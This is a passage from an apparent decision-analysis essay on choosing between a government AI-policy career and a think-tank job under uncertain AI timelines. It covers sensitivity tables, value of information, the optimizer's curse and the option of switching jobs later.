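| Constant hazard rate, median of ten years | 3.9 | 3.9 |
| The same, with 20% moved to arrival after two years | 3.8 | 3.3 |
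| The same, with 20% moved to no arrival | 4.4 | 3.9 |

In the accumulation model, the early tail barely changes the rate. If AI arrives after two years, she has produced 2 units in government and would have produced 6 at the think tank. A 20% chance of losing those 4 units is an expected loss of 0.8 units. If AI never arrives, she produces 67.5 more units in government than at the think tank, and a 20% chance of that is an expected gain of 13.5 units.

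The early tail lowers the total value of both careers by roughly a fifth, so it is only a weak reason to prefer the think tank. In the decisive-moment model, by contrast, the early tail is a real disadvantage for the government career, because there is a 20% chance that the critical moment comes while she is still in a junior role. The late tail does not affect the comparison in this model.

A greater chance of early AI also means that her first years account for more of her expected impact. Assuming a constant hazard, junior posts provide 15% of the expected value when the median timeline is ten years and 31% when it is four. With the four-year median, doubling the value of a junior post raises the rate from 2.5 to 3.2, which is enough to make government the better choice. So someone with short timelines should look hard for an office that lets junior staff draft legislation in their first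 year. With a ten-year median, the prospects for promotion matter more than early drafting work.

A slow start at the think tank also matters more if AI might arrive early. If she produces nothing in her first year there, she loses 3 of the 6 units she would have produced if AI arrives after two years, but only 3 of 90 if it never arrives.

### Inputs that move together

The eight-way table treats the arrival time and the chance of senior rank as unrelated. Baxter and colleagues illustrate the danger of this assumption with a simulation that draws height and weight separately, which will produce people six feet tall who weigh 100 pounds. According to *Structural and parameter uncertainty in Bayesian cost-effectiveness models*, analysts find such correlations difficult to specify and often ignore them.

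In the graduate's case, a correlation between two inputs can matter as much as the inputs themselves. When timelines and the chance of senior rank are independent, the break-even rate averages 5.0 across the eight combinations. If slow timelines always go with the low chance of senior rank, and fast timelines with the high chance, the average falls to 3.9. If the pairing is reversed, it rises to 6.0. Each input has the same two values in all three cases.

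If AI takes twenty years, governments will probably be more involved, which makes senior posts more valuable. Ord thinks double-digit unemployment and strong public feeling could make far more regulation possible by 2035. But more people will then compete for those posts, and Ord warns that people who have spent years predicting catastrophe may have lost credibility. Suppose greater involvement doubles the value of a senior post and competition halves her chance of getting one. With a twenty-year median, the two effects nearly cancel, and the break-even rate is 4.8 instead of 4.6.

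If AI comes quickly, promotion may speed up too, because agencies will need people who understand it and few will have much experience. With a five-year median, the break-even rate was 2.8. If she reaches the middle stage after three years instead of five, and the senior stage after seven instead of twelve, the rate rises to 4.0, which cancels the whole effect of the shorter timeline. It is much less certain that promotion would speed up. A government might respond to an emergency by concentrating decisions among a few senior advisers, which would leave a junior official with even less influence than before.

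Since she has little evidence about the strength of these links, a few consistent scenarios may be more reliable than a simulation with invented correlations. Baxter and colleagues recommend checking that the parts of each scenario can occur together, and consider two to four scenarios enough. If she gives equal weight to a fast world with quick promotion and a slow one with more competition and more valuable senior posts, the break-even rate is 4.5. Without any of these links, it is 4.1. If the slow world brings more competitors but no extra government involvement, it is 3.8. The government job comes out ahead in all three versions, so she doesn't need to know which is right unless the think-tank job is worth nearly 4.

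Links between inputs also make it harder to tell which one is responsible for the uncertainty. The shares of variance calculated above assume independent inputs. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) explains that these shares lose their usual meaning when inputs depend on one another. *Shapley effects* avoid the problem by dividing the joint effects among the inputs, so the shares are never negative and always add up to 100%. For a career decision, it is simpler to follow Baxter and colleagues' advice and treat linked inputs as one group, for example by testing "AI comes slowly and government becomes more involved" as a single change.

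### Which evidence is worth collecting

Baxter and colleagues define the *value of information* as the improvement in the expected result from learning something before deciding. Information has no value to someone if no possible answer would change her choice, so even an input with a large effect on the estimate may not be worth investigating.

Suppose the median arrival time is equally likely to be five or twenty years, and she could find out which. If it is twenty, she enters government, as she would have done anyway. If it is five, she switches to the think tank and gains about 1.2 units. Since there is a one-in-two chance that she switches, the information is worth half of that gain, about 0.6 units, or the value of ten weeks of work at the think tank.

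Now suppose the median is ten years and she doesn't know whether she would stay in government for thirty years or have a 5% chance of leaving each year. The break-even rate is 3.9 in the first case and 2.0 in the second. Knowing which is true would be worth about 6 units, the value of two years at the think tank. This assumes she would never leave the think tank. If she would leave both jobs at the same 5% rate, the break-even rate is 3.1, so government stays ahead and the answer wouldn't change her choice. She therefore needs to know whether she would leave government sooner than a think tank. An internship, or a few conversations with people who left, will give her better evidence on that than another month of reading AI forecasts.

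The table starts with the inputs that can reverse the verdict. The rows about late arrival use the distributions with a four-year median, and the other rows use the base case.

| Input | Change tested | Break-even rate | Does the verdict flip? | How far could better evidence narrow it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model applies | Accumulation or decisive-moment, with the 20% tail | 4.1 or 1.9 | Yes | Partly, by studying when officials in similar posts had most influence |
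| Yearly chance of leaving government | 0% to 5% | 3.9 to 2.0 | Yes, if she would stay longer at the think tank | A lot, through an internship and records of past entrants |
| Chance of no arrival during the career | Constant hazard rate, or a 20% tail | 2.5 or 4.1 | Yes, at about 5% | Very little, since nobody has a long record of such forecasts |
| Median arrival time | 5 to 20 years | 2.8 to 4.6 | Yes, at 5.5 years | Slowly, as AI progresses |
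| Value of the think-tank job | 3 to 4 units a year | 3.9, unchanged | Yes, at 3.9 units | A good deal, by examining what recent recruits achieved |
| Weight of futures in which AI comes late | Full weight to one-third, with the 20% tail | 4.1 to 3.2 | Only below 27% | Very little |
| Value of a middle post | 2.5 to 10 | 3.1 to 5.7 | No, but it comes close | Fairly well, through interviews with officials and the people they advise |
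| Value of a senior post | 15 to 60 | 3.1 to 5.5 | No, but it comes close | Little, because so much depends on the person and the moment |
| Chance of senior rank | 7.5% to 30% | 3.3 to 5.3 | No, unless it falls to 4.5% | A lot, by following everyone who entered in the same year |
| Value of a junior post | 0.5 to 2 | 3.6 to 4.5 | No | A lot, by asking people who hold one |

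## Deciding how far to trust an estimate

In a June 2022 post, tlevin was about 70% confident that more than half of the people starting careers in the effective altruism community should try technical AI safety research. In May 2023, tlevin withdrew that conclusion in a note at the top of the post and recommended AI governance to most of them instead, mainly because governance now seemed more tractable and technical alignment research less so.

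The note doesn't mention timelines, though they may have mattered indirectly, since the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 drew politicians' attention to AI and probably made policy work easier. tlevin stood by much of the original reasoning, so most of the change was in the inputs.

The size of each field was another uncertain input. tlevin argued that adding 0.01% to technical research does more good than adding 0.1% to policy work if the technical field matters more than ten times as much. The percentage a newcomer adds depends on how many people already work in the field. tlevin counted 100–200 technical researchers. Locke_USA, a commenter with over three years in policy, guessed that about 25 people were doing good applied AI policy work. The 200th technical researcher adds about 0.5% to that field, while the 25th policy specialist adds 4% to theirs. On these figures, technical research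 is the better choice only if it matters more than eight times as much.

Suppose someone thinks technical research matters 12 times as much as policy work. If she then decides that technical research is a third less tractable and policy work 50% more tractable, the ratio falls to 5.3. That is below the threshold of eight, so she should switch to policy even though her timelines haven't changed. The threshold is uncertain too. Another commenter guessed that there were 350 technical researchers, and Locke_USA doubted that there were more than 75 policy specialists. Across these figures, the threshold ranges from 1.3 to 14.

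They also disagreed about whether a technical solution would be enough. tlevin reported the view that leading AI companies would adopt a proven solution without being forced, because they don't want to die either. Locke_USA replied that a government might take over the technology during an international crisis and skip safety measures that slowed it down. tlevin conceded having relied too much on the first view. If success requires both a solution and its adoption, its probability is the product of the two chances. With a 20% chance of a solution and a 90% chance of adoption, an extra percentage point on the chance of a solution adds 0.9 points to the chance of success, while an extra point on adoption adds only 0.2. If the chances are 60% and 30%, the extra point on adoption adds more, which favors policy work.

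A change of this kind would hardly affect the graduate's choice between government and a think tank, since both work through policy, but it could easily reverse a choice between government and technical research.

### Whether the numbers are too weak to use

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the chance that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk of a large asteroid impact by combining physics with records of small ones, but AI has no comparable theory, so forecasters have to rely on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade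 each other, yet the median expert gave a 3% chance of extinction from AI by 2100 and the median superforecaster 0.38%.

A good track record isn't enough to decide whom to believe. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives an estimate below 1%. It would take about a hundred million forecasts under one common scoring rule, and a trillion under another, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster would score higher. So a forecaster could exaggerate rare risks for a whole career without anyone detecting it from the scores.

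Narayanan and Kapoor limit their argument to public policy, where governments have to justify costly decisions to people who disagree, and accept that forecasts may help private decision makers. They also think people can forecast AI milestones usefully, because milestones arrive often enough to test a forecaster's skill. But a milestone can be too easy to matter. Metaculus users gave a 96% chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, in a question that defined parity by graduate exams. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the forecast but thought it meant little.

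The inputs to the graduate's model therefore vary widely in quality. Her promotion rates are based on payroll data, but her estimate of the chance that transformative AI won't arrive during her career is almost entirely judgement.

Declining to estimate doesn't give her a neutral option, because she still has to choose a job. Taking the think-tank job for its quick results makes sense only if AI is likely to come soon or senior posts are worth little. A reader of the essay made a similar point about policy, arguing that if forecasts are unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident that restricting AI development would increase the risk.

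Comparing two jobs also requires less evidence than valuing either one. If both reduce the same risk of catastrophe, the size of that risk cancels, like the factor-of-ten error in Christiano's estimate, so the eightfold gap between experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the risk doesn't affect the comparison. The gap matters a great deal if the alternative is a job in global health, because the risk then doesn't cancel.

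A break-even value makes the task easier still, because the graduate only has to judge whether her median arrival time is above 5.5 years. If she can't tell which side of a break-even value her estimate falls on, as with the chance of no arrival, she should treat the jobs as roughly tied and look for other differences between them. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible, and she can apply the same test to a job.

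### Why the option with the highest estimate disappoints

Even if each estimate is right on average, the highest of several tends to be too high. The top option usually ranks first partly because it is good and partly because its estimate is too generous. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that people who take such estimates at face value and choose the highest should expect to be disappointed.

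*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short proof that the highest estimate is, on average, at least as high as that job's true value. Suppose job A has the highest estimate and job B is really the best. A's estimate is at least as high as B's, and A's true value is no higher than B's, so A's error (its estimate minus its true value) is at least as large as B's. B's error averages zero, so A's must average zero or more.

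The size of the effect depends on how many options there are and how much they differ. If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high by 0.56 standard deviations on average with two options, 0.85 with three and 1.54 with ten. If three options instead have true values one standard deviation apart, the best one has the highest estimate 73% of the time. The average overestimate is then 0.54 standard deviations, according to Smith and Winkler's *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), which replaced the figure of 0.22 in their original paper.

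The graduate's model puts government at 3.9 units a year and the think tank at 3. If the jobs were equally good and each estimate had a standard error of 1 unit, one would still look better by 1.1 units on average, so government's lead of 0.9 could easily be noise.

Shared errors make her less likely to choose an option she has overestimated. Suppose two options are equally good and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the option with the higher estimate, which she will pick, is then overestimated. If the errors always match, that chance falls to 50%, so she is as likely to pick an underestimate as an overestimate. Overrating AI policy in general would inflate both of her estimates, but overrating senior officials would mainly inflate the one for government.

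In the 2026 blog post *The optimizer's curse*, the statistician Andrew Gelman stresses that the curse makes a person's estimate for her chosen option too optimistic but doesn't mean she chose badly. When all the estimates are equally noisy and she has no other reason to favour one option, the one with the highest estimate is still the best bet. The ranking can be wrong when some estimates are much noisier than others.

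### Shrinking a noisy estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what a person would have expected before doing the analysis. The noisier the estimate, the closer the result should be to the prior:

adjusted value = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior

w = (spread of true values)² / [(spread of true values)² + (typical error)²]

Suppose the graduate thinks that the AI policy jobs open to someone like her produce an average of 2 units a year, with a standard deviation of 1. Her government estimate rests on guesses about posts she might hold in fifteen years, so she gives it a typical error of 1.5. She can check the think-tank estimate against what recent recruits have achieved, so she gives it a typical error of 0.5.

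| Job | Estimate | Typical error | Weight on the estimate (w) | Adjusted value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 3.9 | 1.5 | 0.31 | 2.6 |
| Think tank | 3.0 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 2.8 |

The think tank is now ahead, but that result depends on her prior. Government would stay ahead if she thought such jobs averaged more than about 2.4 units, or if she kept the average at 2 but thought true values varied twice as much. Ben-Haim asks where anyone is supposed to get such a prior.

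She can base a prior on what people who entered government ten or fifteen years ago achieved in a typical year, including those who later left. She shouldn't then shrink inputs that already come from such records. For example, if she estimated her chance of reaching senior rank from everyone who entered in a given year, she has already corrected that input for optimism.

### Personal fit and timelines

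Lawsen, writing about PhDs as an adviser at 80,000 Hours, thought people should spend less time on timelines and more on whether a particular PhD suits them. He argued that different timelines don't change the value of the options very much, while personal fit can change it enormously. Students differ in whether they have a supportive supervisor and colleagues who work closely together, and in whether they need a PhD for the jobs they want or could go straight into the work.

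One commenter agreed that fit was important but thought the argument was insufficient. The commenter reasoned that if timelines shorten, fewer people should do PhDs, so a student needs a better fit than before to justify one. Lawsen doubted that a community should first decide how many people belong on each path and then allocate them.

Todd agreed that shortening the median AI timeline from 25 years to 20 would have little effect, but he thought the case for long training could depend heavily on the chance that AI arrives within ten years. The thirty-year example supports both claims. The last column below is for someone who completes a six-year PhD and still enters government in an entry-level job.

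| Median arrival time | Chance of arrival within ten years | Break-even rate for government | How much more effective the PhD must make her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 years | 24% | 4.7 | 1.5 times |
| 20 years | 29% | 4.6 | 1.5 times |
| 10 years | 50% | 3.9 | 1.75 times |
| 5 years | 75% | 2.8 | 2.4 times |

The first two rows give almost the same results, but moving from the second row to the last makes the think tank the better job and raises the standard for the PhD by more than half. Forecasters in 2026 differ by nearly as much as those two rows do. The chance of arrival before January 2037 is 46% on Ord's distribution and 76% on Kokotajlo's, although the two distributions are for different events.

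Fit can still matter more. The break-even rate falls by a factor of 1.7 from the top of the table to the bottom, but it falls by a factor of two if the graduate would be half as effective in government as the model assumes, because she hates office politics or can't write a clear memo. Lawsen's advice therefore works well for someone who knows little about her own fit and whose timelines have moved only slightly. Someone who has just become convinced that AI will probably arrive within five years should redo the calculation.

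Her beliefs about fit need evidence too. tlevin went into policy as an interested US citizen who wrote and spoke well, but later decided that these were poor reasons to rule out research without trying it. Rapid promotion in a competitive policy job would have been a good reason. tlevin also noticed that people judge their talents against those of the people around them, so a student surrounded by brilliant programmers may wrongly conclude that she belongs in policy.

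### Starting with the option to leave

In the thirty-year example so far, she never changes jobs. If she can leave, uncertainty about her prospects is less of a reason to avoid the career, provided she finds out how good they are soon enough to act on it.

Suppose the think-tank job is worth 4 units a year. With a ten-year median, it is worth 52.3 units over thirty years, slightly more than government's 51.3. Now suppose she is equally likely to have good or poor prospects in government:

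- With good prospects, she has a 90% chance of a middle post in years 6–12. After that she has a 30% chance of a senior post and a 60% chance of a middle one.
- With poor prospects, she has a 30% chance of a middle post from year 6 onwards and no chance of a senior one.

These average out to the chances in the original example. Her first five years look the same on paper in both cases, but after three years she can tell which case she is in from her managers' comments and the work they give her.

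| Prospects | Value if she stays in government | Value if she moves to the think tank after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 79.1 | 43.9 |
| Poor | 23.5 | 43.9 |
| Average | 51.3 | 43.9 |

If she stays when her prospects are good and leaves when they are poor, starting in government is worth 61.5 units on average (half of 79.1 plus half of 43.9). The review adds 10.2 units and makes government the better place to start. The think-tank job would have to be worth 5.2 units a year, instead of 3.9, to be the better first choice.

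The review doesn't have to be very accurate, since starting in government is still worth 55.9 units if the review gives the right answer only 80% of the time. Her experience doesn't have to transfer perfectly either. With an accurate review, starting in government keeps its advantage as long as she produces at least 2.2 units a year at the think tank afterward, just over half of what she would have produced by starting there.

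Policy experience often transfers. Locke_USA pointed out that people in policy can move between problems, such as AI and biological risks, as their priorities change. But tlevin thought it might be easier to try technical research first and move into policy later than the reverse. The think-tank job can have a review too, and she should include one if she might turn out to be a poor researcher. A review adds more value to the government option here because its possible outcomes differ more.

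All this assumes that she would leave if her prospects were poor. After three years she will have friends in the office, and she may keep expecting a promotion within six months. She can make leaving easier by deciding beforehand what would count as poor prospects, for example having no policy area of her own by the end of the third year.

### Which news arrives in time

Timeline estimates also change, and she may be able to act on only some of the changes. Lawsen noted that if people's timelines shorten because AI has arrived, it is too late to switch careers, whereas they still have time if they learn that AI will take much longer than they thought. That is a reason to act at first as if timelines were short. But it is easier to drop out of a PhD than to get into one at short notice, which favours starting the long path early, and Lawsen wasn't sure which effect was stronger.

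For the graduate, it depends on how much her early work counts towards promotion. Suppose the think-tank job is again worth 3 units a year, and her median arrival time for AI is equally likely to be five or twenty years. If AI hasn't arrived after three years, she will learn which median is correct.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Enter government now and stay | 54.3 |
| Start at the think tank, and enter government at the bottom if AI is slow | 51.3 |
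| Start at the think tank, and enter government with three years' credit if AI is slow | 57.8 |

She should enter government now if it would still treat her as a beginner after her years at the think tank. If those years would count in full, she should start at the think tank and wait for the news.

She may also get useful warning that AI is close. If AI companies automate most of their research two years before the world changes, she will have time to move to more urgent work. But if her median estimate for AI's arrival is five years, there is a 34% chance that it arrives before her three-year review, so she shouldn't count on reaching that review.

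### A checklist for someone else's estimate

1. **Date and author.** Find out when the author made the estimate and whether he or she still believes it.
2. **Event.** Identify what the timeline forecast is dating, and decide whether the work would really lose its value then.
3. **Tails.** Look for the chance of arrival within ten years and the chance of no arrival before retirement. If the author gives only a median, try a broad distribution with the same median.
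4. **Promotion odds.** Check that they include people who tried and failed, and people who left.
5. **Comparison.** Make sure that both jobs have the same unit, the same allowance for who would otherwise do the work, and the same chance to leave.
6. **Noise.** Count how many options the author compared. If the winner also has the least certain estimate, shrink it before believing the ranking.
7. **Break-even point.** Work out how far the most doubtful input must move to change the verdict, and whether it could plausibly move that far.
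8. **Fit.** Replace the author's assumptions about talent, motivation and access to jobs with your own, then run the numbers again.
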